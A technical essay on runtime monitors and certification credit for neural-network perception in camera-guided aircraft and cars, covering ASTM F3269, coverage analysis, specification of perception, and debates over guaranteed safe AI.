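A short perception failure need not be dangerous, even if the monitor misses it. In the deadline calculation for the one-variable runway example, an aircraft that was at the edge of its normal range when a 4 m perception error began stayed inside the 3 m limit for three steps, even with the worst push and no alarm. Once the error returns to normal, the largest possible distance from the centreline shrinks. After 14 steps with normal error, the aircraft could safely go through another such failure.

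This weaker guarantee assumes that the error never exceeds 4 m, and exceeds 1 m only briefly and rarely, rather than that it never exceeds 1 m. The new assumption is easier to satisfy, but it is still about the network. The steering limit from the same calculation needs no such assumption, but at the edge of the normal range it protects the aircraft for only one bad step.

Guarantees that never relied on the network also still hold after a missed alarm. The speed limit in Perception Simplex depends on the lidar, the brakes and the geometry of the obstacle, so it protects the car from a stationary obstacle even if the network fails to detect the obstacle and no perception monitor raises an alarm.

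Statistical guarantees can still hold too, because they allow for some misses. A conformal bound that covers 95% of runs remains valid when a run falls outside it. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes a monitor that guarantees both its confidence in classifying an input as safe or unsafe and the probability that it will reach that confidence for a future input. Such guarantees apply across many inputs or runs, so they don't protect a particular aircraft whose monitor has just missed a failure.

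For that aircraft, Ruchkin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that a run stays safe when it violates the assumptions. If few safe runs fall outside the model and its assumptions, this probability is at most small. They do not prove a lower bound, which would be more helpful.

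## Certification credit under ASTM F3269

Before a camera-guided aircraft can enter regular service, its maker has to convince a regulator that it is safe, normally with evidence from the design and testing of every piece of software on board. Certification credit is the part of this evidence that the regulator no longer requires because the surrounding architecture limits the harm a component can do. For example, if a monitor and a fallback keep the aircraft on the runway whatever the neural network outputs, the maker may have to provide less evidence about the network itself.

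### Design-time evidence for a neural network

In conventional certification, engineers assign each function an assurance level based on how dangerous its failure would be, with A the strictest. The level determines how thoroughly they must specify, review and test the function. The main guidelines are DO-178C for software, DO-254 for electronic hardware and ARP4754A for whole systems.

Some of the usual software evidence is hard to produce for a neural network. Traceability links each piece of code to a requirement, but Cofer notes that nothing in a network's source code corresponds to a stated design intent. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so testing it on a single image runs nearly all of the code but reveals little about the millions of weights.

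*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, offers another route. It describes a runtime assurance architecture for aircraft containing functions that lack the usual evidence. The first edition appeared in 2017. According to NASA, it grew out of the agency's work on drones with several safety monitors, which the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), called "the golden ring for certifying autonomy".

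### The parts of an F3269 system

ASTM uses the term "complex function" for a function that lacks the usual evidence. All other parts must be assured, meaning enough evidence shows that they meet an acceptable level of rigour.

In the one-variable runway example, suppose the aircraft has an assured source for its offset that is accurate to 0.8 m and does not use the camera. The parts could then look like this:

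| Part | Role in the standard | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job but lacks accepted assurance | The camera network and the steering based on it |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and supplies assured data | Calculates the offset to within 0.8 m |
| Predefined bounds | Limits the system must never exceed | 3 m from the centreline |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that would lead out of the safe state | Predicts where each steering command would take the aircraft |
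| Trigger threshold | Limit at which the monitor calls for recovery | A predicted offset of 1.6 m |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Selects the network's steering or the brakes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system within the bounds | Braking, with up to 0.5 m of sideways drift |

The threshold follows from the other numbers. Because of the drift, braking has to start within 2.5 m of the centreline. Let w be the offset from the input manager, and u the distance by which the next command would move the aircraft back. Before the aircraft carries out the command, the monitor checks whether

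|w − u| ≤ 1.6

If the command passes, the next true offset is at most 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.5 m, where 0.8 m is the possible error in w and 0.1 m is the worst push. If the command fails, the aircraft brakes. It is within 2.5 m of the centreline when it starts braking, because it either started there or got there through a command that passed, so it stops within 3 m.

This argument does not depend on the network's error. Even if the network's reports were random, the aircraft would stay within 3 m of the centreline, though the aircraft would soon stop. If the network is accurate to 0.4 m, the aircraft stays within 0.9 m and the monitor never raises an alarm. The network is still worth having, because steering by the assured source alone would keep the aircraft within only 1.3 m.

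ASTM also requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor input and the end of the recovery. The calculation above assumes that the brakes replace a rejected command at once. If the handover took one step, the aircraft could move another 0.9 m in that time. The threshold would then have to drop to 0.7 m, and even the accurate network would cause unnecessary stops.

In the standard, the nominal region is the area inside the threshold, and the recovery region is the area between the threshold and the predefined bounds. After a recovery, the monitor may return control to the complex function, or the system may stay in the recovery region. If the system leaves the predefined bounds, the runtime assurance system has failed.

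### The coverage rule

Designers must also establish where their monitors and recovery functions work. For each recovery function, they determine the set of operating points where they can assure at design time that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor, they determine the set of points where they can assure at design time that it detects misbehaviour. With D_RF1, D_RF2 and so on for the recovery sets and D_M1, D_M2 and so on for the monitor sets, the coverage of the whole system is

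D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

A point is covered if at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work there. Suppose a taxiing aircraft has one monitor that uses satellite navigation and one that finds the painted line with conventional software. To recover, it can brake, or it can steer to the next exit by satellite navigation:

| Situation | Monitors that work | Recovery functions that work | Covered |
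|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, satellite signal | Both | Both | Yes |
| Clear day, no signal | Painted line | Braking | Yes |
| Heavy rain, satellite signal | Satellite | Both | Yes |
| Heavy rain, no signal | None | Braking | No |
| Clear day, satellite signal, another aircraft about to land | Both | Exit | Yes |
| Clear day, no signal, another aircraft about to land | Painted line | None | No |

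ASTM requires designers to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage. Operation anywhere else is outside the standard's scope. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, their account of how the standard's second edition took shape, that designers must either close a gap in coverage with another monitor or recovery function or forbid operation there.

Forbidding operation is hard when conditions change during a run. If the satellite signal disappears in heavy rain, the aircraft is outside its coverage. The designer would have to make the aircraft brake when it loses the signal, while the last known position is still accurate.

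The formula also assumes that monitors and recovery functions are independent. In heavy rain, when a satellite signal is available, the only monitor and the exit manoeuvre rely on the same receiver. A receiver error could both hide the network's mistake and send the aircraft the wrong way during the recovery. Coverage therefore has to be analysed together with shared causes of failure.

### Where an activation monitor fits

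The coverage rule is hard to apply to an activation monitor because designers describe operating points by quantities such as speed, sensor range or weather, while the monitor accepts or rejects patterns of neuron activity. Nobody has a formula that turns a range of activations into the weather conditions in which the monitor detects dangerous errors.

Engineers can measure detection rates for particular conditions, but the rates measured so far fall well short of assured detection. In the runway-detection study by Dario and colleagues, the box monitor missed 80% of the network's errors even on unaltered images. ASTM requires that the monitor "shall detect" behaviour that indicates the system will leave its safe state, and makes no allowance for misses. Under a strict reading, the box monitor therefore covers no points and adds nothing to the union. If it is the only monitor, the whole system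 has no coverage either.

A regulator could accept a very high detection rate instead of certainty, but the standard offers little guidance on how to set that rate. It recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate, but has no matching recommendation for missed alarms.

In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary NASA recommendations, Brat and Pai (2023) also ask that a monitor's specification come from system requirements that experts have validated, and that engineers be able to trace the code back to those requirements. An activation monitor has neither property. If a box accepts activations between 0.2 and 0.6, those limits come from training images, not from a requirement, so the monitor has the same traceability problem as the network.

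They also recommend that a component's monitor keep working under the conditions that make the component fail. An activation monitor reads the neurons of the network it checks, and both depend on the same camera image. A novelty detector may still reduce how often the fallback has to act, but on this evidence it cannot supply the monitor coverage that the standard requires.

### Assured data for the recovery function

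The recovery function may accept only assured data from the input manager, which rules out the network's raw output. An emergency controller that steers by the network's reported offset would not comply, even if engineers had verified all its code. It could serve as a recovery function if it received an assured offset from another source.

The input manager can turn unassured data into assured data, but the methods in the standard suit simple sensors better than cameras. One method is to reject impossible values. ASTM's example is a magnetometer whose readings should lie between 0 and 360 degrees, although the data format permits much larger numbers. A runway offset that is wrong by 4 m can still be possible, so a range check can miss the error.

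The other method is to check whether independently measured quantities agree with a known model of behaviour. For a camera, this again requires an independent position source with a reliable error bound, and a designer who has one can send its measurement straight to the recovery function.

The safety monitor may still look at the network's output. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a debate over whether that output should pass through the input manager first. The published standard requires this, and also requires the checks to preserve the behaviour the monitor is meant to observe. A monitor can therefore compare the reported offset with an assured one without trusting the reported value.

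The bound a monitor checks, and how accurate its position source must be, depend on where the designer draws the system boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues write that runtime assurance can protect a single function, such as combining sensor readings, or a whole aircraft, and that applicants should settle the boundary with the certification authority. If the protected output is the position estimate, the bound is a limit on perception error, and the monitor needs something close to the true position to check it. If it is the steering command, the bound can be a distance from the centreline, and a rougher position source may be enough, as in the 1.6 m example.

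ASTM expects the architecture to let makers upgrade the complex function after certification without repeating most of the certification work. This holds in the 1.6 m example because the safety argument covers every possible network. But if a monitor catches only some failures, engineers have to reassess it whenever they retrain the network.

### How much evidence the network still needs

Everyone in this debate wants strong evidence for the protective parts. Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, require the monitor, switch and recovery system to meet the highest assurance level the complete system needs, which is level A if a failure could endanger lives. Nagarajan and colleagues state the same rule in terms of the complex function. If its job would normally call for level A, the parts that bound it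 need level A. Brat and Pai add that the monitor's level must match the worst outcome it is meant to prevent and must never be lower than the monitored component's own level.

Sources disagree about how much evidence to require for the network itself. ASTM F3269 presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance or a complement to it. An applicant could read this as permission to supply no conventional evidence for the network, but the standard also recommends against using the runtime assurance architecture to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

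The high cost of autopilots for small aircraft motivated Hook and colleagues. Installing a simple two-axis autopilot in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, and the installed system was sometimes worth more than the aircraft. Much of the cost came from certification, which kept a useful safety device out of many cockpits. The researchers proposed leaving the autopilot uncertified and certifying a simpler system that would disconnect it before it became dangerous. The pilot would then take over.

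They still wanted some evidence about the autopilot, and wrote that the controller "need not be a total black box". The case for approval is stronger if tests show that the controller works in part of the flight envelope under stated conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues interpret this as "partial credit" for assurance work already done on the complex function. For a perception network, such evidence might include tests in clear daylight, even though they fall far short of what level A would require.

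*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study funded by NASA and the FAA, applies a similar division to a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off vertically. The highly automated flight software has a low assurance level, while the monitor and a simpler control mode have a high one. Peterson and colleagues found that this arrangement has advantages for certification, and identified monitoring of the safety boundary as the key element. But their monitor checks the aircraft's state, such as its speed and distance from obstacles. With camera perception, the network is meant to estimate part of that state.

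Brat and Pai argue that a component must still meet its own obligations when a monitor is present. Their reasons are that regulators approve the integrated system and that evidence about the component provides a further defence against unforeseen harmful interactions. They also cite ASTM's warning about poor design, since finding out whether a design is poor takes some assurance work. They note that runtime assurance leaves several assurance problems for machine learning unsolved.

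The 1.6 m example suggests that the credit can be very large, though not complete. No report from the network can take that aircraft off the runway, but each alarm makes it rely on its brakes. If braking fails once in a million takeovers, a target of one accident in a billion hours allows one takeover per 1,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 hours of operation without an alarm, whereas demonstrating the accident rate directly would take 3 billion. The regulator would still need evidence about the network, but a test programme could provide enough of it.

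Such a test would miss some of the interactions that worry Brat and Pai. For instance, the network's software might use computing time that the monitor needs, but only in rare situations. ASTM recommends partitioning the system, which reduces this risk. Brat and Pai also want engineers to analyse whether the monitor itself creates new hazards.

There is no agreed formula for how much credit a given monitor should earn. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list the evidence a regulator might want for a trained network, including requirements, representative data, performance on unfamiliar inputs, and checks that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one the engineers trained. They do not address how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger or how to adjust that level, both of which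 must be settled for a monitored network.

Part of the difficulty is measuring what the monitor contributes. In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) write that it is hard to assess how well strategies such as runtime monitoring work, and propose a concept called Assurance Efficacy for doing so. For a perception monitor, any such measure would have to include the rate of missed alarms in each operating condition.

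### What ground-collision avoidance proves

The best-known precedent is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that saved an F-16 pilot in 2016. ASTM uses this kind of system as the first example in its appendices. In that example, the pilot is the complex function, because a licence is evidence of competence but does not cover every way a person can fail. The system returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain.

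Hook and colleagues report that ground collision avoidance systems may prevent up to 98% of accidents in which a military aircraft flies into the ground while under control. This is good evidence that a monitor and a fallback can protect against an unreliable component. It is weaker evidence for monitoring camera perception, because the collision system gets its position information independently of the pilot it supervises.

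Brat and Pai mention a precedent closer to perception, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, which checks satellite navigation by comparing distance measurements from several satellites. A receiver needs four measurements to calculate its position and clock error, so a fifth lets it test whether they agree. The method works because a known formula connects each measurement to the receiver's position, and there is no such formula for runway images.

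Hook and colleagues also describe early flight tests in which they fed a small drone's autopilot position data from a deliberately unreliable source, which could send the drone out of control. A monitor compared successive positions and handed control to a human pilot when the change was too large. It triggered several times in every flight, and the handovers were so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. The researchers concluded that the pilot needs a prompt and forceful alert.

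The tests showed that the handover was feasible, although this kind of monitor misses constant errors. ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function, but a pilot has very little time to react when a taxiing aircraft must begin braking within one second.

In both of the standard's machine-learning examples, the learned component flies the aircraft. One is an autopilot that improves with experience, and the other is a flight controller that learns how the real aircraft differs from its model. The architecture has so far been used more to handle doubtful commands than doubtful measurements. The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration, which followed the 2017 edition, is an exception.

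### The position in late 2026

ASTM's catalogue still listed the 2021 edition of F3269 as active in March 2026. FAA staff helped write the standard, and one of them contributed the autopilot example. Their participation does not commit the FAA to accepting it, and the standard states that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions when the committee wrote it. An applicant who wants credit has to agree with the authority on what the architecture will replace.

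American guidance on machine learning is also unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 final report on research from 2021 to 2024, reports that it is still unclear how to certify such systems with confidence.

A standard specifically for machine learning is close to publication. The European aviation standards body EUROCAE and the US-based engineering organisation SAE International are writing it together, as ED-324 and ARP6983, through a joint committee formed in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented at an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

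That date has slipped. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 working group page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to use the standard without them.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

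The agency's research goes further than its proposed rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new version of its concept paper on AI for comment until 12 August. It adds "advanced automation", in which the human user may be at a remote location or absent. An aircraft that taxied by camera with nobody watching would belong in this category. It would therefore fall outside the first proposal as Ryan describes it.

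In September, EASA (2026) outlined monitoring in general terms in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The paper suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This kind of monitoring can reveal over weeks or months that a network is getting worse, but it does not have to raise an alarm before an aircraft reaches the runway edge. The paper does not say that such monitoring would reduce the evidence required before deployment.

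The same paper does say that assurance effort should depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the AI system, a principle that could support certification credit. It concludes that a software tool that an approved organisation uses on the ground may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. A maker could argue that a monitored network deserves similar treatment. But a monitor that misses some perception errors does not fully verify the network's output, so the argument would work better for a system like the 1.6 m example, where an assured position source checks the effect of every command.

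## Whether monitors only relocate the specification problem

An assured position source can earn certification credit because its requirement is short: report the offset to within 0.8 m, for example. Nobody can write an equally short requirement for a network that reads camera images. This is the basis of a general objection to monitoring, that a monitor doesn't remove the need to specify perception and only passes it on. The objection has four steps:

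1. No specification: correct perception of the open world has no complete formal specification.
2. Need for a check: a safety guarantee requires a check, during operation, that perception is correct enough.
3. Same specification: to make that check, the monitor needs a definition of correct perception, which is the specification nobody has.
4. Regress: the monitor therefore inherits the network's problem, and so does a second monitor that checks the first.

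Engineers also raise this objection. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. A developer of perception systems complained that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead" and thought the model and monitor should provide safety together. Five of the ten had trouble defining metrics for a runtime check.

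### How much of the specification a check needs

The claim that no complete specification exists is hard to dispute. In open environments, the function that engineers specify differs from the one they intended, which Rueß and Burton call a "semantic gap". According to the survey *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers commonly treat their labelled data as the specification because writing one for vision from first principles is so hard.

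A labelled image defines the right answer only for that image, and somebody has to decide which images to collect. One person Heyn and colleagues interviewed had a requirement that images should contain a road, but it did not specify the road's properties. Another had agreed to collect data in varying weather and asked what that meant.

The objection is weakest where it assumes the "same specification", because a check doesn't need a complete specification. The monitored condition only has to imply the assumption in the safety proof, which can be much weaker than "perception is correct". Engineers can sometimes calculate that assumption from the rest of the system instead of writing it by hand. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived the weakest assumption under which their taxiing aircraft stays safe, and they also use such assumptions to extract partial specifications for training and testing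 the network.

### The centreline offset

As a function of pixels, the true offset has no definition that an engineer could write down. As a function of coordinates, it takes one line. Let E and N be the aircraft's position in metres east and north, E₀ and N₀ the surveyed position of a point on the centreline, and ψ the runway's heading, measured clockwise from north. The offset to the right is

y = (E − E₀) cos ψ − (N − N₀) sin ψ

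On a runway that points due east, ψ is 90 degrees. An aircraft 2 m south of the line has N − N₀ = −2, so its offset is 2 m to the right.

The one-variable runway controller tolerates an error of 2.5 m, so the requirement for a report z is |z − y| ≤ 2.5. This requirement has no terms for images, paint or sunlight. A satellite receiver with a known error bound is enough to check it, so nobody has to define which images show a runway.

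Other parts of the specification have moved. The check now depends on the receiver's error bound, the survey and the antenna's position on the aircraft. Engineers know how to specify and test all three, but any of them can still be wrong. If workers repaint the centreline 2 m to one side and nobody updates the database, the monitor compares the network's reports with a line that no longer exists. The offset also doesn't show whether the runway is clear.

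### Solid objects and empty roads

Checking can also be easier than perceiving because the check can ignore most of what the network reports. For example, the geometric lidar checker can trigger braking for a truck without a definition of a truck.

But to keep driving, the car needs evidence that nothing is in the way, and a missing echo is weak evidence of that, as the fog example showed. The checker's specification therefore assumes that every relevant obstacle returns an echo. Whether this holds depends on materials, shapes and weather in the open world. A checker that looks only for solid objects would also miss an open manhole, even with a perfect lidar.

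The objection that monitors only relocate the specification problem is partly right for this lidar monitor. Its specification is a statement about echoes, which is smaller than a list of everything on the road, but that statement can be false in conditions that the lidar may not detect.

### Assumptions chosen so that a machine can monitor them

Seshia and colleagues proposed in 2016 that designers should look for assumptions that a machine can check while it runs. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, turns the proposal into a formal problem with four ingredients:

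- Φ* is the real requirement, such as never touching any object.
- Φ is a substitute that refers only to quantities the machine has access to: its own state, its sensor readings and its commands.
- Σ is the sensor model, which describes all the sequences of readings the sensors can produce.
- Ψ is the assumption to monitor, also expressed in quantities the machine has access to.

The designer needs the machine to satisfy Φ whenever Ψ holds, and needs Φ to imply Φ* in every environment that fits the sensor model. Ψ should also be quick to evaluate and should fail well before Φ does, so that the machine has time to react.

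Seshia's example is a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s past five slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. The real requirement covers every object, including any the car doesn't know about, so the car cannot monitor it. The substitute covers only the objects its lidar detects, over the next two seconds. With a braking distance of 40 m and a sideways gap of 1 m, the assumption is that the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next at less than 0.5 m/s. The other three are beyond the braking distance. The self-driving car re-evaluates this every few milliseconds, without having to predict what any driver wants. (At constant deceleration, a car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s in 40 m, and not the two that Seshia allows, so the limit for the second car should be nearer 0.25 m/s.)

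Seshia worked out those limits by hand, but a program can also find such assumptions. In a second example, a semi-autonomous car has to keep another car in view on a road divided into ten squares. The program searched for ways the other cars could make this impossible and returned three combinations of moves to watch for. If one occurs, the car alerts its driver at least one step before it might lose sight of the car in front.

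The uncertainty about the environment has moved into the sensor model. In the five-car example, the lidar is perfect and its range covers the whole scene, so "all detected objects" means the same as "all objects". Seshia acknowledges that sensors are difficult to model realistically, but considers this easier than modelling environments because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments.

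That is plausible for a wheel-speed sensor and perhaps for a lidar, but much less so for a camera combined with a neural network. A model of that sensor would have to describe what the network outputs for each scene in each kind of light, which is the missing specification again. An object that no sensor registers causes the same difficulty even without a neural network. Because the object is not detected, the substitute requirement Φ remains satisfied even when the car hits it, and the monitor raises no alarm.

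In *RV21 Tutorial VerifAI Scenic*, Seshia later presented a way to generate monitors from simulated data, with a case study in a flight simulator. This reduces the work of writing assumptions by hand, but the monitor then depends on how closely the simulated images match real ones.

### Human performance as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, fill part of the gap with an experiment instead of a definition. Their rule is that a change to an image should not affect a network's decision if it does not affect a human's. They turned this into a requirement that a program can check:

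1. They altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness.
2. About 2,000 participants saw images for 0.2 seconds each and said whether they contained a car.
3. A formula scored how much each alteration changed the image visually, from 0 for no visible loss of quality to 1.
4. For each kind of alteration, a statistical test found the score at which human performance fell significantly.

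Human accuracy on frosted images held up to a score of 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a network be at least as accurate on frosted images up to that score as on the original photographs. A second requirement, which has its own threshold and needs no labels, concerns whether the network gives the same answer before and after the alteration.

None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although this sounds worse than it is. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% when they added noise. The measured drop was 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the upper confidence limit for the drop was

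0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45 percentage points

A network passes only if that limit is zero or less, so it has to score better on the altered images than on the originals, by enough to rule out chance. With the same standard deviation, even a network unaffected by noise would fail about 95% of the time.

The experiment shows that perception can be specified, at least for one narrow property. However, the requirements only compare a network with itself. A classifier that answered "no car" for every image would satisfy both definitions, so engineers still need a separate requirement for accuracy on ordinary images.

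The thresholds also apply only to the task and type of image in the experiment. For frost, the accuracy threshold was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on another dataset's tiny, blurry ones. Hu and colleagues state that a threshold cannot be reused for a different distribution of images, so someone must specify the distribution.

The score for visual change raises the specification problem again. Hu and colleagues base it on Visual Information Fidelity, a formula that had matched human opinions better than other measures of image quality. The formula suits alterations that resemble a local loss of signal plus random noise, but it was not designed for low sun that makes a runway seam look like a painted line. Its output stands in for what a human can see, and nobody has a complete specification of what that output should be.

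A monitor on a moving aircraft could not use the score anyway, because the formula compares an altered image with the original. When it rains on the runway, the aircraft has no picture of the same view without rain. Human-based requirements can improve testing before operation, but they don't provide a runtime check.

### A pedestrian's intention

Suppose a car approaches someone standing at the kerb, and a network has to predict whether that person will step into the road. Surveys and satellite receivers only measure position, so they can't provide the right answer, which depends on the person's intention.

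The controller can still do without it if the car drives slowly enough. Let the pedestrian stand d metres from the car's path and move at up to u metres per second. The car travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared. It needs vt + v²/(2a) metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is farther away than that, the car stops in time. If the car is closer, it keeps going, and its front passes the pedestrian within t + v/(2a) seconds. The pedestrian cannot get in front of it as long as

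v ≤ 2a(d/u − t)

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 7.5 m/s², the highest permitted speeds are:

| Distance from the car's path | Pedestrian may walk (1.5 m/s) | Pedestrian may run (3 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 13 km/h | 4 km/h |
| 1 m | 31 km/h | 13 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 49 km/h | 22 km/h |
| 2 m | 67 km/h | 31 km/h |

This removes intention from the specification and leaves a limit on how fast people move. The car must still detect the pedestrian and notice the first step at once. On a busy street with people half a metre from the traffic, the car would have to crawl. Going faster would require a justified assumption that they will stay where they are.

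Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, use data to estimate a conservative bound on what other agents will do. The bound holds with high probability, and they verify the controller under it. If verification fails, they use the counterexamples to refine the bound. They tried the method on lane changes, with recordings of human drivers.

A similar bound for pedestrians might be that 99.9% of people who face away from the road do not step into it within the next second. Engineers can test this on recordings, which show what each person did a second later, but a monitor cannot wait for the outcome. Even if the bound is accurate, a car that passes 1,000 such people will meet, on average, one who steps out.

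Some tasks cannot be reduced to motion. When a police officer raises a hand, cars must stop even if the road is empty. When the officer waves them on, they may have to go through a red light. A lidar detects an upright object with a moving part, but the meaning of the gesture depends on law and custom, and on whether the person is really an officer. Stopping every time would be wrong if the officer is clearing the way for an ambulance.

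The table compares the two worked tasks:

| Part of the specification | Centreline offset | Pedestrian's intention |
|---|---|---|
| Which images are valid | Disappears, because the check uses no images | Moves to the system that has to detect the pedestrian |
| The right answer | Shrinks to a distance from a surveyed line | Shrinks to where a person could be within a second or so, if the car drives slowly |
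| The permitted error | Shrinks to 2.5 m | Moves to the probability that a prediction is wrong, if the car drives faster |
| Conditions for the check to work | Move to the receiver, the survey and the antenna | Move to data on how people behave |

The "same specification" step of the objection is false for the offset. It is also false for the pedestrian at low speed, but becomes more accurate as the car goes faster. It is true for the officer's gesture, because any monitor that could tell a correct interpretation from a wrong one would itself have to interpret the gesture.

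### Where a chain of monitors can end

The regress of monitors checking monitors continues only if every check is as hard to specify as the thing it checks. On the runway, the network's report depends on everything in the image, but the monitor compares that report with a position derived from satellite signals, whose errors engineers have studied for decades. The regress ends there because the remaining assumptions concern physical quantities with measurable error rates. These assumptions may still be wrong, but engineers can test them without adding another monitor.

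A chain of learned monitors may never get simpler. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns readable rules about the conditions in which a perception system can be trusted. Before deployment, the rules help engineers choose suitable conditions. Their accuracy is often below 100%, so they can admit unsuitable conditions, which is one of the paper's reasons for adding a runtime monitor. That monitor uses the same rules. People can read and correct them, which is an advantage over a box of neuron activations, but a mistake in the rules may go undetected in both uses.

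Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, start from the same difficulty. A self-driving car calculates its actions from a model of its surroundings, and if machine learning builds that model, they see no way to assure its accuracy from a dependability engineering perspective. They discuss several layers of external guards and outline predictive processing as a possible way to build models that can be assured. In predictive processing, a system predicts its next sensor readings from its model and corrects the model when the actual readings differ.

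Comparing whole predicted images with what the camera records could catch errors that a check for smooth motion misses. If the perception network wrongly placed the aircraft on the centreline, the predicted image would show the view from the centreline and the camera image would differ. But the program that predicts the images would have to model how the runway looks from each position in low sun and in rain, so much of the missing specification would move into that program.

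### Runtime checks in guaranteed safe AI

The same dispute has arisen over proposals for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers to provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

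Because such a proof covers only the model, Dalrymple and colleagues want the model, or its relevant parts, to be open to audit or monitoring during operation. If observations suggest the model is inaccurate, a trustworthy backup takes over instead of the controller shutting off, which would be dangerous in a moving car. In their driving example, the backup has a smaller set of safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The design is essentially a Simplex architecture in which the world model is the untrusted part.

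They also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. If a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, then the policy is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a ten-minute taxi run with one step per second, n is 600. The formula then guarantees a probability of at least 94% with ε = 0.0001, but only about 55% with ε = 0.001. Somebody has to establish how often the model is wrong, because the proof doesn't supply ε. For a camera-guided aircraft, this includes how often perception violates its contract.

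Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist, makes the relocation objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers still have to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time listing specific dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't occur.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the other main critique. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to both, quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander. The lander's guarantee covered the design of its onboard software, but not the physical landing or even a short circuit in the computer.

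The reply is that the guarantees are about a model, but the model can be cautious instead of exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will be below 50 degrees is correct at 20 degrees and at 49. Perception contracts and the pedestrian speed limits use the same idea. Such a model is still wrong at 51 degrees, so the reply depends on a runtime monitor to detect when observations depart from the predictions. For example, the developers of a table-tennis robot simulated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has certified an error bound for the springs, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaves differently from the simulated one and switch to a backup.

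A monitor that compares observations with a model's predictions works when the observations are trustworthy. If they come from the perception system in doubt, they can match the predictions and still be wrong, as in the runway run with a constant 4 m error. Such a monitor is better suited to detecting a wrong model of the aircraft's motion, for example when the aircraft skids while perception is working.

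The reply's other main point is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. That is true, and it helps engineers know what to test, but stating the assumptions does not make them more likely to hold.

A comment under Dickson's article argues that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design their own to be verifiable. An airport could do this by burying a guide cable under the centreline so that a simple magnetic sensor measures the offset, but a city cannot make police officers' gestures readable by a similarly simple sensor.

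For concepts such as gestures, Dalrymple and colleagues list as one option a logical specification that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts. The rule "If an officer signals the car to stop, it stops" is easy to express in logic, but neural networks would have to define "officer" and "signals", and the proof would be correct only relative to their outputs.

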